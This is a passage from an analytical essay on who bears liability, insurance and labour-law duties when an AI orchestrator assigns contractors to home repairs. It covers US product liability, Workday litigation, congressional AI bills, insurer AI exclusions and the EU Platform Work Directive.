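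If the orchestrator is a product, most states use one or both of two tests for a design defect. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This is hard to apply to a tenant who doesn't know that an orchestrator exists. The second weighs the design's risks against its benefits, and the injured person usually has to identify a reasonable alternative design that would have reduced the risk. For the boiler, that could be a gas-certificate filter that runs before the ranking. Frankfurt Kurnit suggest that a claimant might also argue, for example, that the system let an AI agent take high-stakes actions without human approval, or that the developer failed to warn about the system's limits.

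A court that refuses to call the orchestrator a product can still hear a negligence claim. The tenant would have to show that the developer designed, tested or monitored the orchestrator carelessly. Frankfurt Kurnit expect such claims to become common, and note that the standard of reasonable care may become stricter as industry practice improves.

### Mobley v. Workday

Discrimination law offers another way to hold a developer liable. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and got none of them. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. Mobley alleged discrimination based on race, age and disability.

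Federal discrimination statutes apply to employers and their agents. In July 2024 the court held that Workday could be the employers' agent because they had allegedly handed it a traditional hiring function, rejecting some candidates and recommending others. An employer that used a spreadsheet to apply its own filter would not have handed over that function. Under this theory the agent is Workday the company, not its software, so it doesn't matter that software cannot consent to act as an agent.

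In May 2025 the court let the age claim go forward as a nationwide collective action open to applicants aged 40 or over. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates, and in June 2026 Frankfurt Kurnit still cited the case only for allowing such claims to proceed.

An orchestrator that rejects applicants performs a similar function, so its developer should take Mobley seriously if the network hires people the law treats as employees. The injured tenant can't simply use the same theory, because it relies on the wording of discrimination statutes. But the court's comparison with a spreadsheet may persuade courts in other cases, since it makes a developer's responsibility depend on how much of the decision its software takes over.

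### Proposals in Congress

Congress has not passed a general law on developers' liability. The Trump administration has favoured enforcing existing liability law over writing new rules. However, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that few precedents show whether the developer or the user pays when an AI agent causes harm. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, thinks existing law is inadequate.

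The AI LEAD Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2025, would largely end the dispute over whether AI is a product or a service by applying product liability law to AI systems. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act* says that injured people, state attorneys general and the federal Attorney General could sue developers on grounds including defective design and failure to warn. The committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* says the Act would cover any lawsuit begun after it passes, even over an earlier injury. Senator Marsha Blackburn's March 2026 draft for a national AI framework would also allow defective-design claims, as PYMNTS's *Sen. Blackburn Releases Discussion Draft of Bill to Set Federal ‘Framework’* (2026) reports.

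Other proposals would protect developers from lawsuits. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would do so if they disclose how they trained and specified their models (VentureBeat, *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data*, 2025). Doctors, lawyers and other professionals who use AI would remain responsible for checking its output. That makes some sense for a doctor reading a suggested diagnosis, but when an orchestrator sends engineers out on its own, no such professional checks its decision before it affects the tenant.

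Two drafts from late 2026 deal more directly with people like the tenant. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers when AI agents cause harm. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, its only Republican backer, would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls the bill's liability provisions ambitious but notes that most of the bill would take 18 months to come into effect.

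The SAFE AI Act may not cover the boiler case. An AI agent that breaks into a stranger's computer has clearly acted against a third party, but an orchestrator that sends a poorly qualified engineer has done the job its developer built it for, only badly, and the engineer did the physical damage. If Congress wants the Act to cover bad assignments, the final wording should make that clear.

### Average performance and the single bad decision

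Suppose that out of 1,000 repairs a month, human dispatchers would send the wrong person to 40 and the orchestrator to 20. But one of the orchestrator's mistakes is to send a tiler to a boiler that smells of gas, because the tiler's profile advertises "boiler room floors". No human dispatcher would make that mistake. The tiler tries to fix the boiler anyway, and the boiler injures the tenant.

The developer would argue that the court should judge the orchestrator by its average performance. It makes half as many mistakes as human dispatchers, and if one strange mistake makes it defective, operators may go back to dispatchers and more tenants will get the wrong person. In *The Reasonable Computer* (2018), Ryan Abbott made the related argument that once a computer is safer than the people it replaces, its manufacturer should be liable only for negligence. Strict liability would discourage the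 safer option, since a human dispatcher's employer is liable only when the dispatcher was careless.

But a system that makes fewer mistakes can still cause more harm. Suppose an ordinary wrong assignment causes $200 of harm on average, while sending a tiler to work on a gas boiler causes $20,000. The dispatchers' 40 mistakes then cost $8,000 a month, while the orchestrator's 19 ordinary mistakes and one strange one cost $23,800. If the strange mistake happens only once a year, the orchestrator's average falls to about $5,650 a month, less than the dispatchers'. The two are equal when the strange mistake happens about once every five months. A developer that wants to rely on averages should therefore measure injuries and losses as well as wrong assignments, which takes a long time when accidents are rare.

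The tenant has a stronger reply, which is that a design-defect claim compares the orchestrator with a better version of itself, not with human dispatchers. The comparison with dispatchers helps an operator decide whether to buy an orchestrator, but one that is safer than a dispatcher can still have a defective design. If a filter costing a few hundred dollars would have stopped the system from ever assigning a tiler to a boiler job, the developer should have included it, whether the system's error rate was 2% or 0.2%.

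The EU rules also favour looking at the single decision. A tenant can reasonably expect a qualified person to repair a gas boiler, and sending a tiler looks like an obvious malfunction, so the court might presume a defect. The malfunction would be less obvious if the orchestrator had sent a competent plumber who lacked one specialist gas qualification, although the result could be just as bad.

Still, a court can't treat every wrong assignment as proof of a defect. Any system that assigns 1,000 repairs will assign some wrongly, and a change that prevents one mistake may cause others. For example, a filter that accepts only engineers with five years' experience might leave 30 tenants without heating in January because too few engineers qualify. The court would have to consider how the proposed fix affects all the jobs, so average performance matters in this comparison too.

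It is probably better to start with the single decision, see whether a reasonable change would have prevented it, and then use the averages to check that the change wouldn't have made the system worse overall. The tiler case is easy because a simple certificate filter would have prevented the decision.

Liability is difficult to assign when no reasonable design or testing could have prevented a mistake. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, the lawyer Donald Hawthorne questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if AI agents remain risky even when companies take reasonable care. Under negligence, the injured tenant would bear the loss. Requiring the developer to pay would spread the loss across everyone who buys the orchestrator, but the developer would be closer to an insurer than to the maker of a defective product.

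## Who bears the cost of bad work and uninsured harm

Most failed repairs hurt nobody. If a tap still drips, someone has to go back, and the contracts between the landlord, the operator and the plumber usually determine who pays for the second visit. Businesses can divide that cost among themselves more or less as they like.

The same contracts can determine which company pays an injured tenant's claim, but they can't take the claim away. A clause in the tenancy agreement excluding the landlord's liability might not protect the landlord either. Clifford Chance's *Agentic AI* (2026), a guide for companies that buy AI agents, lists death and personal injury caused by negligence among the liabilities that some jurisdictions don't let a contract exclude.

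### Four kinds of error

The four possible errors in the boiler case (specification, matching, workmanship and checking) can occur on almost any job. If the only loss is the cost of fixing the work, the type of error normally determines who bears it.

A specification error is a wrong or incomplete description of the job, or a wrong instruction to the contractor. Whoever introduced the mistake normally pays for it. If the landlord gave the wrong address, the landlord pays for the wasted trip. If the tenant reported a split pipe and the orchestrator ordered a new tap washer, the operator pays. The plumber who fitted the washer did what the contract required and can still claim the price, although a court might expect the plumber to report an obvious leak.

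In a matching error, the description is right but the orchestrator sends an unsuitable person. The operator normally bears the cost, because the client paid it to find a suitable person. It can pass the cost on to a contractor who lied about a qualification, but will usually struggle to pass it on to the developer.

Bad workmanship is normally the contractor's problem. The contractor has to redo the job without charge or lose some or all of the fee.

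A checking error means approving bad work or rejecting good work. Approving a repair doesn't normally excuse a hidden defect, so the operator may still have a claim against the plumber. But the operator has already paid, and recovering $150 can easily cost more than $150. In practice the operator often bears the cost of approving bad work, while the contractor loses money when good work is wrongly rejected.

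### How small error rates add up

Suppose a job has five steps: describing it, choosing the contractor, instructing them, doing the repair and checking it. Each step goes right 98% of the time, errors are independent, and nobody corrects an earlier mistake. All five steps then go right in about 90.4% of jobs (0.98⁵). The other 9.6% are faulty, or about 96 of the housing association's 1,000 repairs a month.

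The share of faulty jobs depends heavily on whether the steps fail independently and whether anyone corrects mistakes. If the same difficult 2% of jobs went wrong at every step, only 2% would be faulty. The share also falls if a plumber notices that the task description is wrong and rings the operator. But if the steps fail independently and nobody corrects anything, each has to go right about 99.6% of the time to keep the share at 2%.

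An operator could estimate its error rate by sending an inspector to 50 randomly chosen jobs each month. If 9.6% of jobs are faulty and the inspector can recognise the faults, the inspector will find about five faulty jobs a month on average, and the chance of finding none is only about 0.6%.

The same audit is likely to miss rare dangers. If 1 job in 500 leaves a boiler leaking carbon monoxide, the chance that a sample of 50 jobs includes none of these is 0.998⁵⁰, or about 90%. Even after a year of monthly audits, there is about a 30% chance that the inspector has never seen one. By then the operator will have carried out about 24 dangerous repairs.

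Inspections are more likely to catch dangerous repairs if they focus on the riskiest type of work. If both of the month's dangerous repairs are among its 300 gas jobs, inspecting 50 gas jobs gives about a 31% chance of finding at least one, compared with 10% if the 50 are drawn from all jobs. Taking a gas reading after every boiler repair would be better still, because it wouldn't depend on which jobs were sampled.

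Audits and averages can also hide the difference between a person's slip and a wrong rule in software. Suppose 2% of gas certificates have lapsed, so that without any checks, six of the 300 monthly gas jobs would go to someone uncertified. A dispatcher who checks every certificate but misses one lapse in 50 would send an uncertified engineer about once every eight months. An orchestrator that ignores expiry dates would send one six times a month. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, gives the example of a factory where one badly calibrated vision system passes an entire defective production run, which leads to thousands of identical claims.

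A wrong rule is at least easier to find and correct than human carelessness. A single test job with an expired certificate could reveal it, and one correction would fix every later job. Telling a tired dispatcher to be more careful rarely works as well. Human errors aren't always independent either, since a company can train all its dispatchers to make the same mistake.

### What the contracts provide

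Standard terms tend to move the cost of errors away from the company that wrote them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk promise to do tasks in a "competent and workmanlike manner". A customer can reject work for good cause and owe nothing, but can't get a refund after approving it. So if an orchestrator approves bad work, its user loses the payment, at least under the site's terms.

Amazon supplies results "as is", with no guarantees, and takes no responsibility for screening workers. It limits its total liability to a customer or worker to the fees it earned from that user's tasks over the previous 12 months. Customers and workers must also cover claims against Amazon that arise from their tasks. Amazon closed the site to new customers on 30 July 2026, but existing users can continue under these terms.

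AppliedAI, an Abu Dhabi company, runs the Opus Partner Marketplace, where contractors perform tasks that help customers automate their work. Under AppliedAI's *Terms of Use* (2025), contractors must cover its losses, without limit, if their negligence leads an outsider to sue it. The terms cap AppliedAI's own liability at what the contractor earned in the previous six months, or $1,000 if the contractor earned nothing. Its clients have no liability under the terms.

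A contractor who earned $6,000 in those six months could therefore recover at most $6,000 from AppliedAI but might owe it $2 million. The terms don't require contractors to have insurance, so AppliedAI could probably collect very little of that amount. Under the terms, AppliedAI has no right to supervise contractors, but it can check their work and withhold payment. It therefore has a remedy for bad work and can still argue that it doesn't control the people doing it.

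An operator that builds its orchestrator on a commercial AI model accepts a third set of terms. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* provide the model's outputs "as is" and require the customer to decide whether they suit its purpose and whether a person should review them. Anthropic indemnifies its customers against claims that the service or its outputs infringe someone's intellectual property, but not against claims for injuries. Apart from such indemnities, neither side is liable to the other for more than the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, even for negligence or a defective product. The terms also exclude indirect losses, which might include an operator's payment to an injured tenant.

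OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) make customers responsible for what agents do on their behalf, including purchases, and for supervising those agents in a way that fits the task's possible consequences.

Clifford Chance consider this a common pattern, in which the customer bears most of the risk of an AI agent's actions even if it configured the agent correctly. They suggest that customers with large or bespoke deals ask for higher caps, wider indemnities and access to the agent's logs. A small operator that buys a standard product is unlikely to get any of these. The developer's position is defensible, because a company that charges $10,000 a month can't easily insure every boiler repair its customers arrange. But the operator can then recover little from either the developer or the contractor when something goes badly wrong.

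### What insurers cover

The operator may have insurance of its own. US businesses usually buy commercial general liability (CGL) insurance, which covers claims by outsiders for injury and property damage. Until recently these policies didn't mention AI, so insurers paid for AI-related losses they had never priced. Insurance lawyers call this "silent AI", according to Lyons.

In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms that most commercial general liability (CGL) insurers build on, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for injury and property damage "arising out of" generative AI. PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reproduces the wording, which defines generative AI as a machine-learning system trained on data and able to create "content or responses". An orchestrator that runs on a language model clearly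 fits this definition. Another form, CG 35 08, applies to products and completed work, so it could remove cover if a boiler injures someone a week after the engineer has left.

The broker Gallagher warns in an alert, *What construction companies should know*, that the exclusion may apply even when AI is just one contributing factor. Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, describes a contractor who uses AI for only one estimate on a job. If that estimate contributes to a later claim, the insurer might refuse to pay.

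The exclusion also applies to AI that someone other than the policyholder uses. The contractor in the boiler case may never have used an AI tool, but their insurer could argue that the injury arose out of the operator's orchestrator, which assigned the job and approved the photo. The contractor would reply that it arose out of a badly fitted flue. US courts often read exclusions narrowly, but many have read the phrase "arising out of" broadly, so it is hard to predict who would win. The insurer W.R. Berkley's "absolute" exclusion leaves less room for argument because it applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity", as quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*.

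An orchestrator that checks only whether a contractor has $2 million of cover could miss the policy's exclusions, which matter most. The operator would need to see them too.

It isn't clear how many policies contain these exclusions. Trades Coverage, a company that sells insurance to contractors, counted 2,369 exclusion records in force across the US by the end of July 2026. Each record is a filing with a state regulator that lets an insurer use an exclusion, not a policy. The headline *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) therefore goes further than these figures support. The article does show serious interest among insurers, since Chubb, Travelers, AIG and other large insurers had filed ISO's forms or their own versions by April. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) quotes a lawyer who expects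 the real extent to become clear only as businesses renew their policies.

John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned that broad AI exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty", Saini (2026) reported in October in *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*. Brokers benefit when cover is easy to sell, but the dispute over the contractor's policy suggests that his concern is reasonable.

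Cyber insurers have mostly clarified their wording rather than added exclusions, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026). But their policies are still poorly suited to losses from a bad assignment. Most are written for a security event, such as a break-in, whereas an orchestrator that sends the wrong engineer is using access that the operator gave it. Some insurers may decide that a costly decision by an agent working as designed isn't a cyber event. Cyber policies also usually exclude physical injury. Even where a policy covers AI, the limit may be low. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim.

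A few specialists sell the missing cover. Armilla AI (2026) advertises up to $25 million of cover per organisation, including cover for autonomous agents. The startup Testudo planned a policy covering injuries resulting from reliance on AI outputs. It intended to sell to companies that use other firms' AI systems rather than to developers, so an operator that bought its orchestrator would qualify more easily than one that built its own. AIUC, another startup, ties its insurance to a technical standard and to audits that try to make agents fail, and charges less for safer systems (Fortune (2025)).

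Insurance premiums based on safety would give operators a reason to fix their matching rules, but insurers have little claims data for setting them. Li adds in *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* that agents don't always behave the same way twice and often leave thin records of what they did. Those records also matter after an accident. Insurance Business' *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* describes a likely dispute in which the customer blames the developer's system, the developer blames the customer's settings, and nobody knows which policy should pay.

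### Dividing the boiler loss

Suppose a court assigns 40% of the fault for the tenant's $2 million injury to the contractor, 45% to the operator and 15% to the housing association. The contractor has $250,000 of insurance and no other assets, while the operator and the association can pay whatever they owe.

The contractor's share is $800,000, so $550,000 of it is unpaid. In some US states each defendant in such a case pays only its own share, and the tenant goes without the $550,000. Other states make the defendants who can still pay cover the unpaid amount in proportion to their fault. Here the ratio of the operator's fault to the association's is 45 to 15, so the operator pays $412,500 and the association pays $137,500. English courts generally let the injured person collect the whole loss from any defendant liable for it, and that defendant has to recover what it can from the others.

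Two contracts then change who ends up paying. The operator promised to indemnify the association, so the operator takes over the association's $437,500. The operator also has a claim against the developer, limited to 12 months of fees, or $120,000 at $10,000 a month.

| Who pays | Each pays only its own share | Solvent parties cover the shortfall | After the indemnity and the developer's payment |
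|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's insurer | $250,000 | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Operator | $900,000 | $1,312,500 | $1,630,000 |
| Housing association | $300,000 | $437,500 | $0 |
| Developer | $0 | $0 | $120,000 |
| Tenant's unpaid loss | $550,000 | $0 | $0 |

The operator was 45% at fault but ends up paying 81.5% of the loss. That share assumes the developer pays the full $120,000, but the developer could argue that it sold the orchestrator "as is" and owes nothing. If the contractor's insurer also uses an AI exclusion to refuse payment, the operator's total rises to $1.88 million.

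The division would change again if the orchestrator was defective, because the developer's cap wouldn't limit a claim by the tenant.

The association could still end up paying. If the operator can raise only $1 million in all, including anything from the developer, the tenant is $750,000 short after the contractor's insurer has paid. Where the law lets the tenant collect that amount from the association, the association pays it and is left with a worthless claim against the operator. A generous indemnity may therefore be a poor reason to choose the cheapest operator.

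### Defendants who cannot pay

Lawyers call someone judgment-proof if they don't have enough money to pay what a court might order. The people they injure don't get full compensation. The economist Steven Shavell's main concern in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) was that such people also have too little reason to prevent harm.

Suppose an uninsured gas engineer has $250,000 in savings. A thorough flue test costs the engineer $40 in time and reduces the chance of a $2 million injury from 2 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000. The test prevents an average of $200 of harm per repair, so it is worth doing.

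If the engineer is liable for every injury, careful or not, the test reduces their expected payments only from $50 to $25 per repair, so it isn't worth the $40 it costs. If the engineer is liable only for negligence, doing the test removes the liability and saves the full $50, so they do it. But if the engineer has only $100,000 in savings, the test reduces their expected payments by at most $20 and isn't worthwhile under either rule. This matches Shavell's conclusion that negligence law keeps people careful at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does, though not at every level.

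Engineers have other reasons to be careful that Shavell's model leaves out. They can lose their certificate or their customers, or in serious cases go to prison, and most don't want to harm anyone. The model therefore probably overstates how careless a poor but conscientious tradesperson would be. It better fits companies that someone deliberately set up with few assets.

Shavell also found that judgment-proof people have less reason to buy insurance. An engineer with $10,000 in savings who buys $2 million of cover is mostly paying to protect other people. An orchestrator can make this worse by ranking contractors on price. If full cover adds $15 to the price of each job, the ranking favours contractors without it, and those who bought it have to drop it or lose work. The operator would then favour contractors who can't pay for the harm they cause, as Arlen and MacLeod argue hirers have a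 reason to do, even if nobody at the operator intended it.

### Compulsory insurance or liability higher up

One remedy is to require contractors to have insurance. Many countries require it for drivers, and most employers in Great Britain must have at least £5 million of cover for injuries to their staff. US federal law requires most interstate trucking companies to have at least $750,000 of cover. In the boiler case, the same minimum would reduce the contractor's shortfall from $550,000 to $50,000. But the trucking minimum dates from the 1980s and has lost most of its value to inflation, and it would have paid for only a tiny part of the $604 million verdict in Dallas.

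Insurance guarantees some money for the tenant, but it makes contractors more careful only if the insurer can tell who is careful and adjust the premium. That is hard to do for a self-employed engineer whose work the insurer never sees. If the insurer charges everyone the same, a contractor with assets to lose may become less careful, because the insurer now pays for the harm. A fixed premium also costs more per job for contractors who do less work. At $1,200 a year, it adds $1 to each job for an engineer who does 1,200 jobs a year, but $20 for one who does 60.

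Alternatively, the operator could be made liable for its contractors' wrongs as well as its own. It would then owe 85% of the boiler loss, or $1.7 million, and could recover $250,000 from the contractor's insurer. With the association's $300,000, the tenant would get the full $2 million, even in a state where each defendant normally pays only its own share. The operator would also have a strong reason to check that its contractors are insured and to stop using careless ones.

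The main objection is that a careful operator would pay for mistakes it didn't make. It would pass the cost on to landlords, and it might drop small contractors who do good work but can't afford much insurance. These are real drawbacks, but tenants currently bear part of the cost of injuries, and the operator can at least spread that cost over 12,000 repairs a year.

A more serious weakness is that the operator may also be unable to pay damages. A startup with a rented orchestrator and 200 contractors, or a subsidiary of a larger company, may own almost nothing. Moving liability up the chain would then only shift the shortfall from one insolvent party to another.

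If a network chooses, instructs and checks its contractors, it is probably better to make the operator liable and require it to have insurance. Its insurer could set the premium using the orchestrator's logs, gas readings and complaints, which is far more information than an insurer has about one engineer. Requiring contractors to have a minimum level of their own insurance still makes sense in dangerous trades, partly because the same engineer also works for people outside the network, but not for the small tasks on RentAHuman.

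The law would also have to limit what insurers can exclude. Otherwise, an operator could buy the required policy with a generative AI exclusion, and the insurer might refuse the claims the requirement was meant to cover. British motor insurance law already stops insurers from relying on some policy terms against injured third parties, and a similar rule could apply here.

The required amount of insurance should depend on how many jobs a single rule controls. A policy that pays up to $2 million per claim and up to $4 million a year in total would cover two boiler injuries like the tenant's. If the orchestrator ignored expiry dates on every gas job, a third injured tenant that year would again depend on what the operator could pay.

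## What is owed to the contractors

The people who work for a network can also lose out. An orchestrator might reject a good repair because the photo of it was blurred and withhold the engineer's $150, or stop offering the engineer work after two bad ratings. The engineer's options depend mostly on whether the law treats them as an employee, although an operator owes some duties to all contractors.

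A self-employed contractor can claim the agreed price, and some places have additional rules. Under New York State's Freelance Isn't Free Act, a business that hires a freelancer for $800 or more must provide a written contract and, unless the contract sets another date, pay within 30 days after the freelancer finishes the work. Jobs over a 120-day period count together toward the $800, so someone who answers tenants' calls for $200 a week would qualify after four weeks.

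Contractors also have some legal protection from injury. In Great Britain, section 3 of the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires an employer to protect people other than its employees from risks that its business creates, as far as is reasonably practicable. In R v Associated Octel (1996), a contractor's employee suffered burns while repairing a tank at a chemical plant, and the House of Lords upheld the plant owner's conviction. An operator whose records show asbestos behind a bathroom wall therefore risks prosecution if its orchestrator sends a plumber to drill there without a warning.

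Employees get much more, typically a minimum wage, paid holiday, sick pay and some protection against dismissal. That is why companies and workers dispute who counts as an employee.

### How courts decide employment status

Whatever the contract calls the worker, courts deciding the worker's legal status consider who sets the price and method, whether the worker can refuse jobs, who bears the financial risk and how many other customers the worker has. The same worker's status can differ between an injury claim and a claim over what the worker is owed, because in the second the court is usually applying a statute meant to protect workers.

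In *Arrêt n°374 du 4 mars 2020* (2020), the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, defined employment as work under someone with the power to give orders, check that the worker follows them and punish failures. An orchestrator does all three if it specifies which valve to replace first, demands a photo and offers less work to anyone who departs from the instructions.

Detailed instructions also leave the worker few business decisions to make. An independent plumber can earn more by quoting well, working out a faster method or winning loyal customers. If the orchestrator sets the price and the method and keeps the customer's contact details, the plumber can earn more only by working longer hours.

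The UK Supreme Court reasoned in much this way in Uber v Aslam (2021). It unanimously rejected Uber's argument that its London drivers were independent businesses and that it was only their booking agent. Uber set the fares and the contract terms, penalised drivers who declined too many trips, used passengers' ratings to manage them and kept their contact with passengers to a minimum. The court held that the drivers were "workers", a category in UK law between employees and the self-employed. Workers are entitled to the minimum wage and paid holiday, but not to protection against unfair dismissal.

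The court also held that the drivers were working whenever they were logged on in their licensed area and willing to accept trips. Suppose a contractor in a similar position is logged on for 40 hours and completes 25 one-hour jobs at £16 each, earning £400, or £10 per logged-on hour. At the UK minimum wage of £12.71 for adults, the operator would owe another £108.40. The result might differ if the contractor was also available to rival networks during those hours.

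### The French and Dutch rulings for Uber

More recent rulings have gone the other way. On 9 July 2025 the Cour de cassation rejected a driver's claim to be an Uber employee. According to Eurofound's *France highest court rules that Uber drivers are independent contractors* (2025), the drivers chose their own hours and routes and could refuse trips, work for competitors or find private clients.

The court had kept its 2020 test, but Uber had changed how it worked. Ranc (2025) explains in *Uber (enfin) sous le seuil de la subordination*, a note on the judgments, that Uber did so partly to comply with a 2019 transport law. The app now showed drivers the minimum price and the distance before they accepted a trip. It still disconnected a driver who refused three trips, but the driver could reconnect almost immediately. Ranc expects other platforms to copy these changes.

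A Dutch court ruled in 2021 that Uber's drivers were employees. Eurofound lists algorithmic management and the disciplining effect of ratings among the court's reasons. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal overturned the ruling on 27 January 2026. Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) reports that the appeal court gave weight to the drivers' investment in their own cars, their exposure to financial risk and their freedom over hours and trips, but stressed that other Uber drivers could still be employees. According to the adviser network GGI, the Dutch Supreme Court had already accepted that two drivers doing identical work may have different statuses.

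These rulings conflict less with Aslam than they seem to. The British drivers had to show only that they were workers, which is easier to establish than employee status, and their case concerned Uber's practices in 2016. The French and Dutch courts had to decide whether drivers were employees under a system that controlled them less tightly.

Even if two engineers in a repair network signed the same contract, one who does five jobs a month for the operator could be self-employed, while one who takes its jobs all day at prices the orchestrator sets is not.

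### The US federal position

The main US federal law on minimum wages and overtime, the Fair Labor Standards Act, covers employees but not independent contractors. To tell the two apart, courts ask whether, as a matter of economic reality, the worker depends on the company or is in business for themselves.

The Department of Labor has been moving towards a test that favours contractor status. In May 2025 it told its investigators to stop applying a 2024 rule that weighed six factors without ranking them. In February 2026 it proposed a replacement that would give most weight to control over the work and the worker's opportunity for profit or loss. The proposal largely revives a 2021 rule, under which requiring a worker to obey safety law, carry insurance or meet an agreed deadline did not count as control. Under the proposal, an operator could require a gas reading without looking more like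 an employer, which seems sensible.

The department's view is not final, because workers can sue without its help and courts interpret the statute themselves. States also have their own wage laws, and some, including California, make it harder to classify someone as a contractor.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), better known as the Platform Work Directive, requires courts to presume that a person working through a digital labour platform is an employee if the facts indicate "direction and control". The platform then has to prove otherwise, which helps the worker because the platform holds most of the evidence about how its software works.

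The presumption has important limits. National law still defines direction and control, so a platform that a French court already considers not to direct or control its workers may never trigger it. Ranc doubts that it will apply to Uber. The presumption also covers only work from 2 December 2026 onwards, and countries don't have to apply it in tax, criminal or social security cases.

The directive's rules on software matter more to genuine contractors, because most of those rules also protect self-employed people. The main exception is safety. The duty to assess the risks of automated management and the ban on using it to put "undue pressure" on people protect only employees. An engineer whose orchestrator schedules 14 jobs in a day would have to establish that they are an employee before relying on that ban.

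### Whether a network with one client is a platform

These duties apply only to a "digital labour platform", which Article 2 defines as a person or company that provides a service, at least partly by electronic means, at the recipient's request. Organising paid work by individuals must be a necessary and essential part of the service, and the provider must use automated systems to monitor people or make decisions about them.

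The network operator in the boiler case probably qualifies as a platform. It sells repairs to the housing association, cannot do so without organising engineers, and uses an orchestrator to choose and check them. The definition does not require more than one client. The developer owns the software, but a platform keeps its duties even when an outside supplier manages its systems.

It is less clear whether the directive applies if the association drops the operator and runs the orchestrator itself. Under the directive's preamble, a platform may be the recipient of its own service, or may provide it to another company in the same group. A court could also treat the tenants who report repairs as the recipients. But the preamble excludes businesses for which organising the work is only a "minor and purely ancillary component". The association could argue that its service is housing, and that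 using software to book plumbers doesn't make it a labour platform.

That argument is good for a landlord with ten flats but weaker for one that arranges 1,000 repairs a month, since keeping homes in repair is a large part of what a landlord does. If the argument succeeded, an organisation could avoid the directive by bringing the orchestrator in-house, even though the engineers' work stayed the same. A court that cares about the directive's purpose should be reluctant to allow this, but no EU court has yet had to decide.

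A shop like Andon Market would almost certainly fall outside the definition even if it were in Paris, because hiring a painter is incidental to its business of selling books and candles. A website that only lists plumbers also falls outside, but the definition may cover one whose software matches plumbers to jobs and handles payment.

### Intermediaries

Some engineers will have a contract with a plumbing firm that supplies them to the operator. Under Article 3 of the directive, countries must ensure these engineers get the same protection as those who deal with the platform directly, including, "where appropriate", by making the platform and the intermediary jointly liable.

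Suppose a plumbing firm goes bankrupt owing an engineer €3,000 in wages for work the firm arranged through the operator. With joint liability, the engineer could claim the whole amount from the operator, which would then join the firm's other creditors. Without joint liability, an operator could avoid its duties by putting a small company between itself and everyone who does the work. But "where appropriate" gives countries considerable discretion, and an engineer who has never heard of the operator may not know they can claim from it.

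### Information and limits on data

Platforms must tell people which automated systems they use, what those systems monitor, which main factors affect decisions and how important each one is. They must provide this information before recruitment begins for recruitment systems, and by the first working day for systems that directly affect the person. They must also provide it before any change that affects working conditions. An operator that ranks engineers with a formula would have to disclose roughly how much price, speed and safety count. An operator that lets a language model choose will struggle to comply, because the operator may not know how much each factor counts.

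The directive also bans some uses of data outright. A platform may not process data on a person's emotional state or private conversations, collect data while they are not working or offering to work, or try to predict whether they will join a union. It may not infer their health, ethnic origin or religion. It may check that a selfie matches the photo an engineer supplied earlier, if data protection law otherwise allows this, but it may not search a database of faces to identify the engineer.

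These bans are hard to comply with when the orchestrator is built on a language model, because it reads whatever people write. If a plumber cancels with the message "back at the hospital again", the model could infer an illness and offer the plumber fewer jobs, although nobody designed it to. The operator needs to keep such messages out of the ranking and test that this works. The operator can't rely on the plumber's consent because, according to the directive, people who depend on a platform for work may not be free to refuse.

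### Human decisions and human review

Article 10 requires a "human being" to make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a person's account or contract, or any equally harmful decision. The platform must also have enough trained staff to oversee its systems, with authority to override them and protection from dismissal for doing so. At least every two years, it must evaluate how automated decisions affect the people who work through it.

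Article 11 gives people the right to an explanation of any decision that an automated system makes or supports, and to a contact person they can discuss it with. If the platform suspends an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The person can then ask for a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. If the decision infringed the person's rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, offer compensation.

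For the engineer with the blurred photo, this would mean a written reason for withholding the $150 and a person to phone who can look at the boiler's gas reading instead of the photo. That is more useful than a right to go to court, because of the cost of suing over $150.

Article 11 doesn't protect people who count as "business users" under an older EU regulation on online platforms. That regulation covers businesses that use a platform to reach consumers, and it has its own complaints procedure. An engineer repairing boilers for a housing association may therefore keep Article 11's protection, while one who finds private households through an app may have to use the older regulation's procedure.

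### Four of 27 countries

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write all this into national law. Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* that 23 of the 27 missed it. Haász (2026) lists the four that met it as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia, and adds that about ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had put parts of the directive into effect.

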